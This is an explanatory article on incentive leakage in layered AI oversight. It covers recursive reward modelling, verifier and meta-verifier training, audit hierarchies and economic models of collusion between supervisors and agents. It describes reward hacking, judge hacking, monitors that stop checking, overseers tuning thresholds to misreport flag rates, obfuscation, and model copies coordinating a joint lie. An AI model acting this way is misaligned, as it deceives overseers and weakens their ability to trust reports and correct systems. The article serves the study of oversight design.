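# Incentive leakage across layers of recursive AI oversight

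## Layers of oversight and how rewards can distort their reports

In layered oversight, one party does some work, a second checks the work, and a third checks the checker. Companies, tax authorities and police forces have long overseen people this way. AI developers now use AI models in these roles because the models produce more work, and harder work, than people can check alone.

The *principal* is the person or body the system serves. The *agent* does the work. The *monitor*, the lowest checking layer, looks at the agent's work and produces a *signal* about it, such as a flag, a score or a written criticism. An *overseer* is any layer above the monitor that uses, grades or adjusts that signal.

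The principal rarely sees the work and has to rely on reports. When a reward depends on a report, it can increase because the conduct improves or because the report changes while the conduct stays the same. *Incentive leakage* is the second case, in which a reward at one layer changes what another layer reports, so that the report departs from what the monitor observed. The term is not established. Researchers write about collusion, capture, judge hacking, loss of vigilance and obfuscation, each of which covers only part of the subject.

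### Reinforcement learning, reward models and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The system does not need to think about reward for this to happen. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" in this sense, where training incentivises a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely. Words such as "incentive" and "gain" need not imply anything more when applied to a model.

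Unlike a game, most useful work has no built-in score, so developers often learn the reward from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes how to do this. A user gives feedback on outcomes, a *reward model* learns from it what the user wants, and that model then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. The user only has to recognise a good result and need not know which actions led to it. Nor does the user have to comment on every action, which would be impractical because reinforcement learning can take weeks of playing time to learn one Atari game.

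Reward hacking means earning a high reward through flaws in the measurement, without doing what the user wanted. Leike and colleagues divide it into gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and tampering, where it interferes with the feedback, the code or the memory that holds the reward. They illustrate gaming with an earlier Atari experiment, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward the model assigned went up, while the true game score fell sharply. Fresh feedback during training lets the user correct such loopholes, but *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) notes that live human feedback is hard to organise, so developers use fixed reward models in place of human judgement.

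### Why people want AI help in judging AI work

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that human supervision does not scale easily because an agent can act faster than a person can review its work and can work outside the reviewer's expertise. People who supervise under these conditions take shortcuts. Research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) found that experienced developers supervising coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests.

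More time would not always help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a safety test implies about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out.

Developers use a model as the *judge*, whose verdict sets the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural in AI development for a model of the previous generation to judge the next. The judge is then likely to be weaker than the model it judges.

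### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues list kinds of work that people can hardly judge without help: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, or the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. For such work they propose *recursive reward modelling*, which trains each AI system on feedback from people assisted by a previously trained system.

1. The user judges some simpler kind of work without help. Reward modelling on this feedback produces agent A1.
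2. A1 helps the user to judge the work of a new agent, A2, which does something harder. The reward model for A2 learns from the user's assisted feedback.
3. At every later step k, the agent from the step before, A(k−1), helps the user to judge A(k).

The helper may supply background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the internal workings of A(k), or solve a sub-problem that the user has split off. A(k−1) learns to assist with judging, a different task from the one A(k) learns. Developers need not train the agents strictly one after another, and Leike and colleagues think joint training may work better in practice. The agents may also share parameters or even be copies of one model.

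Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Giving it feedback takes a long time, since the user would have to read each novel to the end. An assistant agent can summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user then draws on this material to judge the book. Each of these tasks concerns one aspect of the book and involves far less text than writing it. Most educated people could do them, so reward modelling can train an agent to do them too.

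All this assumes, as Leike and colleagues state explicitly, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to a problem in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time, but verifying one is quick. They concede that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as giving it, although they argue that judging becomes easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, makes the recursive scheme conditional on the same assumption.

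In plain reward modelling, the agent offers some x and the user checks whether a condition φ(x) holds, so the problem has the form "there exists an x such that φ(x)". With one layer of help, the agent A2 offers x, the helper A1 responds with y, and the user judges x in the light of y. The form is now "there exists an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)". To check x against every y, the user needs A1 to give the most damaging response available. The user's rating of x trains A2, and the user's rating of y trains A1. If A1's reward favours responses that make x look good, the user learns only that some x and some y pass together, which is a much weaker check.

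The original proposal left two problems open. First, the user has to divide the judging into parts that together cover every aspect of the work, since A(k) may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Second, a small mistake by A(k−1) could cause a larger one in the training of A(k), and so on up the chain, unless ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, limit the errors. If the errors stay within bounds and reward modelling produces aligned agents, one can argue step by step that the whole hierarchy is aligned, as in a proof by induction. The user's share of the judging shrinks as k grows.

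Leike and colleagues liken the result to a company. Each manager, with help from other teams, evaluates only the people who report to them and raises or lowers their salaries accordingly. Managers are in turn evaluated on their teams' performance, and so on up to the chief executive. The user takes part at every level, for instance by teaching managers how to evaluate. If every employee is very competent, the company can do work that no single person could do or even assess.

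Even a competent manager gains by rating the team generously if the manager's superior learns about the team's performance mainly from those ratings. Competence also makes the generous ratings more convincing. The scheme protects against this by having the user present at every level, but the user becomes less present at each level as the hierarchy grows.

Later writers have not settled the matter. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the scheme as a tree of people and models that consult one another, and calls it "a very open question" whether such a tree is aligned. He adds that the models could "jockey for control" of the tree if they value the final output differently. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the method can combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds it premature to rank recursive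 reward modelling against its alternatives for production use.

### Monitors of monitors and audit hierarchies

In recursive reward modelling, the helper supports a person who gives the verdict. A *monitor of monitors* is an AI system that grades or checks the judgements of another AI monitor, without a person deciding each case. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, call the upper system a "judge of judges". It receives the original prompt, the model's answer and the first judge's evaluation, and it assesses that evaluation. They see a need for this system because developers use AI judges widely but rarely examine their verdicts.

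A working case comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs and used a second model, the verifier, to score them at 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier's reward for its score was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s the score that human experts gave to the same proof. That left a gap. Say that the experts gave a proof 0.5 because one step was missing. A verifier that also answers 0.5, but complains about a step that is in fact sound, earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the gap with a third model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score. The new reward was a product:

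R(verifier) = R(format) × R(score) × R(meta)

An analysis built on an invented fault can now receive no reward, even if the verifier's score is right. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so these two figures alone don't show whether the analyses improved or only came to suit the meta-verifier.

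An *auditor* is a model or person that decides whether to flag a piece of work as faulty. An *audit hierarchy* is a chain in which auditors check the agent and a higher body checks the auditors. In US financial auditing, for example, accounting firms audit companies and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for companies that develop the most advanced AI. This body would set standards, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. The paper's suggested inspection methods include having a second auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit.

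| Design | Layer | What its reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Agent A(k) | A reward model that learns from the user's assisted feedback |
| | Helper A(k−1) | The user's rating of its help |
| Monitor of monitors (the proof-checking case) | Proof writer | The verifier's score |
| | Verifier | Agreement with expert scores, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade |
| | Meta-verifier | Agreement with expert grades |
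| Audit hierarchy | Company | Customers', insurers' and regulators' response to the audit |
| | Auditor | Fees from clients, and continued accreditation |
| | Oversight body | Funding, and the goodwill of those who appoint its board |

### Five routes of distortion

An overseer may control a monitor and also be judged on the figures it produces. For example, a compliance team might set an alarm's sensitivity and earn a bonus for a low number of alarms. The team can then reduce the number of alarms by lowering the sensitivity, without falsifying any reports.

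In other designs, the monitor is rewarded for persuading the layer above it. Kenton and colleagues train a *critic*, a model that writes criticism of an answer to help a judge reach a verdict, in a form of debate between models. The critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the judge's votes that go to the answer. This rewards sound criticism if the judge can recognise it. Otherwise it rewards whatever sways the judge, which Kenton and colleagues call judge hacking. The helper in recursive reward modelling has a similar incentive, because its reward comes from a user who cannot judge the work without help.

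*Collusion* occurs when two layers misreport together because both gain from it. Economists see it in inspectors who side with the organisations they inspect, and Agarwal and colleagues expect a similar risk between a model and its auditor. Training that rewards both models whenever an answer passes is enough to cause it, even without a bribe or secret agreement. *Capture* is a related problem in which a checking body comes to serve those it should check, or some other outside interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of capture by the AI industry, the auditing industry or any single government, and proposes significant representation on the oversight board for people from outside both industries.

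A monitor may also stop checking when checking no longer increases its reward. Suppose each check lowers a monitor's reward by 0.1 and each fault it catches adds 1. Checking then raises its expected reward only while more than one output in ten is faulty. Once the agent improves beyond that point, the monitor gets more reward by passing everything unread, and its lack of reports looks the same as if it had checked and found no faults. Agarwal and colleagues observed this in a small coding system with fixed rewards. As correct programs became common, the auditor raised no objection in 99.7% of cases at one checkpoint. They also cite work by Bova and others on auditing markets that identifies "declining incentives for vigilance".

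In the last route, developers train the agent on the monitor's score without changing the monitor's settings or rewards, and the agent learns to produce whatever the monitor passes. The frozen reward model in the Atari experiment failed in this way. So did the judge in Kenton and colleagues' baseline runs. Without a critic to help it, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were right. When the agent learns to hide its conduct from the monitor, researchers tend to call this obfuscation.

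### A worked example

In a hypothetical example of the first route, an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad. The monitor gives each output a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. It flags 80 bad outputs and 45 good ones, so it misses 20 bad outputs and reports a flag rate of 12.5%.

The overseer, which sets the threshold, now receives a reward for a low flag rate. It raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 30 bad outputs and 5 good ones, and the reported flag rate falls to 3.5%. To the principal, the agent appears to have improved by almost three quarters. But the agent's work hasn't changed, and the monitor now misses 70 faults instead of 20.

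A reward for many flags encourages the overseer to lower the threshold instead. Suppose the monitor then flags 95 bad outputs and 405 good ones. Only 5 bad outputs now escape, but the reported rate is 50%, and the principal may conclude that the agent has become much worse.

| | Original threshold | Reward for few flags | Reward for many flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 80 | 30 | 95 |
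| Good outputs flagged | 45 | 5 | 405 |
| Reported flag rate | 12.5% | 3.5% | 50% |
| Faults missed by the monitor | 20 | 70 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 86% | 19% |

The low miss count in the last column is less useful than it seems, because people may not have time to review every flag. If they can review 125 flagged outputs, they can check every flag under the original threshold and find all 80 bad ones. A random 125 of the 500 flags in the last column would include about 24 bad outputs.

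The share of correct flags is misleading in the other direction. It rises from 64% to 86% when the overseer raises the threshold, so a principal who checked only the flagged outputs would conclude that the monitor had become more reliable. But the share of bad outputs among those not flagged also rises, from 2.3% (20 of 875) to 7.3% (70 of 965). A principal can discover this only by checking some of the outputs that the monitor passed.

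### Leakage and honest error

The monitor missed 20 faults at the start because it was imperfect. These misses are not leakage, since no reward had yet affected the threshold. One can distinguish leakage from ordinary error by asking how the report would change if the reward changed but the agent's work stayed the same. The original 20 misses would remain, but the 50 that came later would disappear once the overseer had no reason to keep the threshold high.

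A more accurate monitor makes fewer honest errors, but an overseer who gains from a low flag rate can raise its flagging threshold as easily as a less accurate monitor's.

Honest errors can lead to leakage, especially when developers train the agent on the monitor's verdicts. A monitor that wrongly passes one unusual kind of fault does little harm while that fault is rare. But training on its verdicts makes the fault more common, because the agent earns full reward each time it commits the fault. Bowkis and colleagues describe this effect in research by AI agents trained on human approval, where the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A monitor's error rate before such training can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

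## Economic theory of one overseer between a principal and an agent

Since the 1980s, economists have studied collusion between a checker and the party it checks. Their basic model has a principal, an agent, and a single checker between them, called the supervisor. With no other checking layer, the supervisor is both monitor and overseer. Economists use these models to study when the supervisor will report what it observes truthfully, and they take what it observes as given. Inspection games, a separate branch of the theory, also cover whether the checker bothers to look.

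### Tirole's model and collusion-proof pay

The standard model comes from a 1986 article by Jean Tirole. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) sets out a simpler version that Tirole published in 1992. The principal wants an agent to supply a good, and the agent knows whether its cost is low or high. A supervisor finds proof of a low cost with some probability when the cost is low, and never when it is high. The agent knows whether the supervisor has proof, but the principal sees only whether the agent delivers and what the supervisor chooses to show.

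The proof is *hard* information, which means that the supervisor can hide it but cannot forge it. An invoice for cheap materials might be an example. The principal cannot punish a supervisor for hiding the invoice, because that supervisor looks just like one who searched and found nothing. A supervisor who found no invoice cannot produce one, so the assumption rules out false accusations, and the supervisor can lie only by claiming to have found nothing.

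Suppose the agent's cost is 20 or 30, with equal probability, and the good is worth 50 to the principal. An offer of 20 attracts only a low-cost agent, so the principal gains 30 half the time, or 15 on average. An offer of 30 attracts either kind, so the principal always gains 20. The principal therefore offers 30, and a low-cost agent makes a profit of 10. If the principal had proof that the cost was low, it could offer 20 instead, so hiding the proof is worth 10 to a low-cost agent.

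If the supervisor and the agent could not make secret deals, a fixed wage would be enough to keep the supervisor honest. Tirole (1985) pointed out in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that a supervisor on a fixed income has no reason to lie. But when secret deals are possible, the agent can give up part of its 10 in return for the supervisor's silence, and both gain at the principal's expense.

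The principal can respond by paying the supervisor for proof. How much it must pay depends on how well bribes work. A bribe has to stay secret and often takes the form of a favour, so it may be worth less to the receiver than it costs the giver. Let k be the share of its value that survives, and let Δ be the agent's gain from silence. The agent will give up at most Δ, so silence can bring the supervisor at most kΔ. The supervisor's pay prevents collusion if

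pay with proof − pay without proof ≥ k × Δ

In the example, Δ is 10. If side payments lose 40% of their value, k is 0.6, and the principal must pay the supervisor at least 6 whenever it produces proof. If the supervisor's reward were 4, the agent could hand over 8, of which the supervisor would receive 4.8, and both would be better off. If the reward is 6, the agent would have to hand over its entire 10 to match the principal's offer, so it has no reason to try.

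The agent never pays a bribe under this scheme, but the threat of one still costs the principal money. Suppose the supervisor finds proof in half of the low-cost cases, which is a quarter of all cases. The principal then pays 26 in that quarter (20 to the agent and 6 to the supervisor) and 30 in the rest, an average of 29. It would pay 30 without a supervisor, and an average of 27.5 with an incorruptible, unpaid one. The supervisor's information is therefore worth 2.5, but the principal keeps only 1. The share it loses is exactly k, so the supervisor would be useless if side payments lost none of their value.

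In the original 1986 model, as Baliga notes, side payments lose no value, but the supervisor and the agent dislike risk. The principal can offer the supervisor the full 10 for proof and recover the expense by paying a lower wage when there is no proof. The cost of preventing collusion is then the extra pay that a risk-averse supervisor demands for accepting an uneven income.

### Reports that the supervisor can forge

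Many reports are *soft* information, meaning that the principal cannot verify them and the supervisor can claim to have seen anything. Baliga takes examples from Dalton's 1959 study of industrial managers, who invented employees and overstated the cost of equipment. Dalton also describes a chemical solution that was about three times its intended strength, even though the chemists' regular samples all showed ideal values.

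With soft information, the pay that stops a supervisor from staying silent also encourages false claims. A supervisor who found nothing can say that the cost is low, and the principal will then offer the agent 20. If the cost really is low, the agent accepts and the supervisor collects 6. If the cost is high, the agent refuses, and the principal loses the 20 it would have gained from the good.

In one case in Tirole's working paper, soft reports are worthless. A supervisor samples the pieces that a worker makes and can understate the number of faulty ones. The principal observes only delivery. If secret payments are possible, the supervisor and the worker send whichever report brings in the most money and share the proceeds, so the principal gains nothing from hiring a supervisor.

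Baliga shows that the principal can do better by asking the agent as well, since the agent also knows what the supervisor found. In other models, a second supervisor provides this kind of cross-check. The two report at the same time, and with the numbers used here the principal pays for delivery as follows:

| Reports | Agent receives | Supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a low cost | 20 | 6 |
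| Both report that the supervisor found nothing | 30 | 0 |
| The reports differ | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor who invents a finding now contradicts the agent and earns nothing. The supervisor can't buy the agent's agreement either, because the lie would cost the agent 10 and bring the supervisor only 6. When the supervisor has found a low cost, the two could both deny it, but the agent would again have to hand over its whole gain of 10 to make up for the supervisor's lost 6. The principal pays 29 on average, the same as with hard information. Baliga also considers a principal who bribes one party to contradict the other in order to avoid paying either of them. To prevent this, the principal forfeits a large sum whenever the reports differ.

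These rules make honesty a stable outcome, but not the only one. Suppose both parties always report that the supervisor found nothing. A supervisor that alone reported a low cost would still receive nothing, so it has no reason to deviate, and a low-cost agent keeps its profit of 10. The payment rules do not determine which of the two outcomes will occur.

Baliga's scheme also depends on the loss in side payments. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) replaces this assumed loss with a reason bargaining can fail. In its model, the supervisor has only imperfect information about the agent's cost. The supervisor needs to know the actual cost to agree on the most profitable joint lie, but an agent that revealed a low cost would lose its profit to the supervisor. The two therefore fail to agree on some profitable lies, which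 benefits the principal.

The supervisor is therefore most useful to the principal with partial information about the agent's cost. A clue unrelated to the cost has no value. But a supervisor who knows the cost exactly can pay the agent just enough to cover it and keep the rest. The two then act as one party, and their reports are worthless to the principal. If the supervisor is indifferent to risk, the principal does as well as if it saw the clue itself, while a risk-averse supervisor makes the information more expensive.

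### When collusion costs the principal nothing

In Tirole's model the evidence harms the agent, so the agent will pay to suppress it. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor that monitors the agent's effort and found that, with hard evidence, possible collusion does not raise the principal's costs. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, explain that the principal pays the agent only when the supervisor proves that the agent worked hard. The supervisor and agent cannot forge this proof, and the agent would lose its pay if the proof were hidden, so the agent has no reason to bribe the supervisor.

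Suppose that effort costs the agent 10 and raises the project's chance of success from 25% to 75%. Without a supervisor, the principal has to pay 20 for each success to make effort worthwhile, which comes to 15 on average. With a supervisor that finds proof of effort half the time, the principal can instead pay 20 for each proof and nothing otherwise. An agent that works then receives 10 on average, just enough to cover its effort, and one that doesn't work receives nothing.

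A supervisor could still threaten to hide the proof unless the agent shares its pay. Angelucci and Russo note that a tiny bonus for reporting good news removes this temptation. Such a bonus would not solve Tirole's problem, because a high-cost agent there has no proof of its high cost that the principal could reward. Kessler's companion paper, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), concludes that a principal does better by monitoring what an agent does than by testing for an unknown ability. It also finds that collusion adds a cost only when the supervisor can falsify the evidence.

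Angelucci and Russo analyse the remaining case, effort monitoring with soft reports. If the supervisor and the agent can make secret deals only after the agent has acted, they choose the most profitable reports regardless of what the supervisor saw, so the supervisor is useless and the principal's bill returns to 15. If they can also make deals beforehand, the principal can lower its bill by rewarding both only when the project succeeds. The supervisor then wants the agent to work, so it promises not to extort money later, since an agent that expected extortion would have less reason to make an effort. With the numbers used here and a 40% loss on side payments, their formula gives an average bill of 13.8. The improvement depends on the project's success or failure being publicly visible. This is a form of *ground truth*, a check on correctness that does not depend on any layer's report.

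When rewarding supervisors creates a risk of extortion, Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, find that tolerating some bribery can be better. Having to pay a bribe to hide bad work still punishes the agent for that work, while extortion punishes an agent that did nothing wrong.

The later paper *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) argues that the principal can prevent collusion at no extra cost even when reports are soft. The principal does this by choosing the pay scheme at random and revealing the choice only to the supervisor. In the paper's example, a company wants to open a branch at the better of two sites, but the manager would privately gain 10 from the worse one. The supervisor knows which site is better, and the company draws one of three contracts with equal probability.

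| Contract | Manager and supervisor receive for the true report | Manager and supervisor receive for the false report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 22 and −11 | 22 and −11 |
| B | −22 and 11 | 0 and 0 |
| C | 0 and 0 | −22 and 11 |

Honest reports bring each party 0 on average. Suppose the manager offers the supervisor 5 to join in a false report. The supervisor accepts under A, where the report doesn't affect its pay, and under C, where the false report gains it 11. It refuses under B, where lying would cost it 11. The manager ends up with 27 under A, −22 under B and −17 under C, an average loss of 4. No other bribe works either. The manager cannot tell whether a supervisor's agreement is worth buying, much as a used-car buyer cannot tell whether a willing seller has a bad car. The scheme needs a supervisor that can bear a loss of 11. For supervisors that cannot, von Negenborn and Pollrich offer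 a version that gets arbitrarily close to the same result.

### A monitor with its own bias

All these supervisors care only about money, so they misreport only when doing so earns them more. An AI monitor might instead favour a different result from the one the human wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a weak monitor that oversees a stronger agent and compares three levels of power for the monitor.

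The right action, θ, is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The agent learns θ before it acts, but the monitor and the human do not. If the agent takes action a, each party loses the square of the distance between a and its own ideal:

- the human loses (a − θ)²
- the agent loses (a − θ − b)²
- the monitor loses (a − θ − w)²

Here b is the agent's bias and w is the monitor's. An agent with b = 0.3 always wants an action 0.3 above the right one. The monitor learns b before the agent acts, for instance by reading the agent's written reasoning. The human does not see b and has to decide in advance how much power to give the monitor.

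The least powerful monitor can only approve or reject. If it approves, the agent chooses θ + b. If it rejects, the action is fixed at 0.5, the best choice for a human who knows nothing about θ, and the human's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Bergemann and colleagues compare this to systems in which a trusted model decides whether to use an untrusted model's output. The monitor approves if (b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w², so even this monitor is too lenient towards an agent biased in the same direction as itself. For example, a monitor with w = 0.1 approves agents with biases up to about 0.41, while the human would reject any bias above about 0.29.

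A monitor with more power can restrict the agent's actions, much as software permissions limit which tools an AI agent may use. The monitor sets a maximum of 1 + 2w − b if the agent wants higher actions than the monitor does, and a minimum of 2w − b if the agent wants lower ones. If their biases differ by 0.5 or more, the monitor fixes the action at 0.5 + w.

The monitor sets the agent's rewards when it has the most power. It adds a reward of −2(b − w)a, which makes the agent choose θ + w, as the monitor wants. Bergemann and colleagues liken this case to reward modelling and to the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training.

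Writing d for b − w, the human's average losses are:

| Monitor's power | Human's loss for a given b |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject | b² if the monitor approves, 1/12 if it rejects |
| Restrict actions | d² − (4/3)\|d\|³ + 2wd(1 − 2\|d\|) + w² if \|d\| is below 0.5, otherwise 1/12 + w² |
| Set rewards | w² |

If a monitor has w = 0.1 and an agent has a bias of 0.3 with probability p and no bias otherwise, the human's expected loss is 0.09p with approval, 0.0027 + 0.0607p with restriction, and 0.01 with reward-setting. Approval is best if p is below about 9%, restriction between about 9% and 12%, and reward-setting above that.

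| Probability that the agent is biased | Approve or reject | Restrict actions | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.0045** | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | **0.0087** | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | **0.0100** |

More power always helps the monitor, since it can still do everything it could do before. But more power can hurt the human, because the monitor uses it to correct the agent towards the monitor's own ideal. This is clearest when the agent has no bias and, left alone, would choose exactly what the human wants. A monitor that only approves or rejects lets it do so. A monitor that can restrict actions bans everything below 0.2, because it finds the agent's choices too low. A monitor that sets rewards pushes every action up by 0.1.

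The monitor's power helps the human when the agent is biased. An unrestricted agent with a bias of 0.3 causes the human a loss of 0.09. The monitor limits the agent to actions of at most 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.063. A human who could see the bias would choose a limit of 0.7 and lose only 0.054. Reward-setting reduces the loss to 0.01. The human's best choice depends on how often the agent is biased and on how biased the monitor is. If p stays at 5% and w varies, reward-setting is best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, restriction is best between about 0.06 and 0.08, and approval is best above that.

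### A menu that makes honest reporting pay

Bergemann and colleagues prove in Proposition 10 that the human can do better than any of these arrangements by limiting the monitor to a prepared list of reward schedules. The list has one schedule for each bias the agent might have, so the monitor's choice works as a report, b̂, of the agent's bias.

For actions between 0 and 1, the schedule adds a reward of −2b̂a. This cancels a bias of b̂, so the agent behaves as if its bias were b − b̂. After an honest report, the agent has no bias left and chooses θ. But if the list contained nothing more, a monitor with bias w = 0.1 that saw an agent with b = 0.3 would subtract its own bias and report 0.2. The agent would then have a bias of 0.1, which is what the monitor wants.

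To prevent this, each schedule also allows two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one equally far below 0, but no other actions outside the range from 0 to 1. The schedule sets the reward for the high extreme so that the agent prefers it to an action of 1 only if the agent's remaining target, θ + b − b̂, is above 1. This cannot happen after an honest report, but if the monitor has understated the bias, it happens whenever θ is close enough to 1. The low extreme deters overstatement in the same way.

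The human does not need to know the monitor's bias, only a limit W on its size. The high extreme must lie beyond

1 + W + √(W² + 2W)

which is about 1.56 if W is 0.1. Put the extremes at 1.6 and −0.6, and let the monitor with w = 0.1 again report 0.2 when it sees 0.3. In nine cases out of ten it gets the action it wants. In the tenth, when θ is above 0.9, the agent jumps to 1.6. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.030, compared with 0.01 after an honest report. Honesty is the monitor's best choice for every bias up to the limit, and the human's average loss is zero.

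The proof assumes that the monitor sees b exactly. Suppose its reading is 0.05 too high or too low, with equal probability, and it reports that reading honestly. The agent then takes one of the extreme actions in 5% of cases, and the human loses about 0.022 on average. The human would lose only 0.0125 if the same monitor could choose rewards freely. In this example, the menu is worse for the human than a free choice once the reading error exceeds about 0.027. A monitor that interprets an agent's written reasoning is unlikely to measure b that precisely.

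The human's loss also depends on the limit assumed for the monitor's bias. If the human builds the menu for biases up to 0.1 and the monitor's bias is actually 0.3, the monitor does best to understate the agent's bias by about 0.17. The agent then takes the high extreme in about 17% of cases, and the human loses about 0.107 on average, more than if the action were fixed at 0.5. A higher limit protects against this but requires more extreme actions. For W = 0.5, the high extreme must lie beyond about 2.6.

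The human must also be willing to let the agent take the extreme actions. These are meant never to occur, but the threat works only if the agent can take them and sometimes would. When the monitor reports no bias, the menu with extremes at 1.6 and −0.6 offers the agent a bonus of 0.36 for either extreme and nothing for any action between 0 and 1. An unbiased agent declines the bonus only because, in the model, its dislike of an action grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. A real agent that disliked extremes less might take the bonus even after an honest report. This might be tolerable if the actions are prices or quantities, but no sensible developer would allow or reward an extreme action such as deleting a company's records.

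The model also leaves out side deals between the monitor and the agent. Suppose the monitor reports 0.2 for an agent with a bias of 0.3, and the agent promises to stop at 1 instead of jumping to 1.6. Both are then better off than after an honest report, so the menu would not ensure honest reporting if they could keep this agreement.

### From wages and bribes to training rewards

Bergemann and colleagues give three readings of what it could mean for a trained model to have preferences. On the literal reading, a model's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. On the metaphorical reading, they are a compact description of stable choices, with no claim about what goes on inside the model. In support of this reading, they cite studies in which GPT models' choices often passed standard tests of economic consistency, and in which larger models' choices better fitted a single ranking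 of outcomes. On the normative reading, consistent preferences are a standard that one can expect strong AI systems to approach, since competitors in a market could exploit inconsistent ones. The mathematics can apply to AI models on all three readings. But measured preferences can change with the prompt, so a bias of 0.1 in one setting may have a different value in another.

Wages are the part of the theory that applies least well to AI oversight. In Tirole's example, collusion is costly only because the principal has to pay the 6. Bergemann and colleagues treat training rewards as free and unlimited, since a developer can increase a number without paying anyone. On that assumption, the condition for collusion-proof pay is easy to meet if the evidence is hard. If the evidence is soft, a large reward for reporting faults also makes it more profitable to invent them, so the developer gets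 more false alarms. Human supervisors can also resign or run out of money, so many of the economic models include a minimum income for them. A developer can give an AI model a negative reward without worrying about either.

Models in training have no money to pass to each other, and the 40% loss on side payments has no obvious counterpart. Bribes between people often aren't money either. Tirole's working paper cites Crozier's research on French public organisations, in which foremen usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. Between models, a shared reward for every answer that passes can act as a bribe. A simple form of Tirole's condition still applies, which is that the monitor's reward for proving a fault must be at least as large as its reward for letting the answer pass.

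Risk aversion may not carry over to AI models. A training algorithm that increases average reward treats a guaranteed reward of 5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. If a model's preferences match that training objective, the model would be indifferent to risk, and there would be no need for the extra pay that risk-averse supervisors demand. Experiments are needed to test whether a model's choices in use follow this pattern.

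The result on well-informed supervisors could matter more for AI than for people. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, the principal benefits because the supervisor and the agent know different things and so fail to agree on a joint lie. In recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues allow the helper and the agent to be copies of the same AI model. Two copies may be able to predict each other well enough to coordinate on a joint lie, even if they never communicate.

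The distinction between hard and soft information carries over most directly to AI oversight. An input that makes a program crash is close to hard evidence, because a monitor can withhold it but cannot invent one that still crashes the program when someone else runs it. A score, or a complaint that a proof step is unsound, is soft, which is why Shao and colleagues' verifier needed a meta-verifier to check its complaints. Kessler's result suggests rewarding the agent for verified good news where possible, such as a proof that a computer proof checker accepts, so that the agent has no reason to bribe the monitor to stay silent.

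## Economic theory of overseers who check other overseers

A principal who doubts its monitor can add an overseer to check it. But that overseer may be just as corruptible or lazy, and then it needs its own overseer. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asks whether this infinite regress makes enforcement impossible.

Hurwicz thinks that a chain of overseers checking other overseers need not go on forever. Some rules need no guardian. For example, a device that slashes tyres can enforce a car park's ban on leaving by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, obey the rules on ethical grounds and have the power to discipline those below them. Voters can remove an elected official whose subordinates take bribes. Self-interest may also be enough to make officials enforce the rules. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and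 passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

In all these cases, the chain of guardians ends at someone or something that gains nothing from a false report. Hurwicz also suggests a circle of three guards, which has no such end. The first guard protects a treasure, the second checks the first, the third checks the second, and the first also checks the third.

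### Occasional checks from outside

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) considers shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive and are assumed never to collude. The best contract may have the shareholders send in the external auditor at random, so that they pay for only some external audits but the internal auditor always risks exposure.

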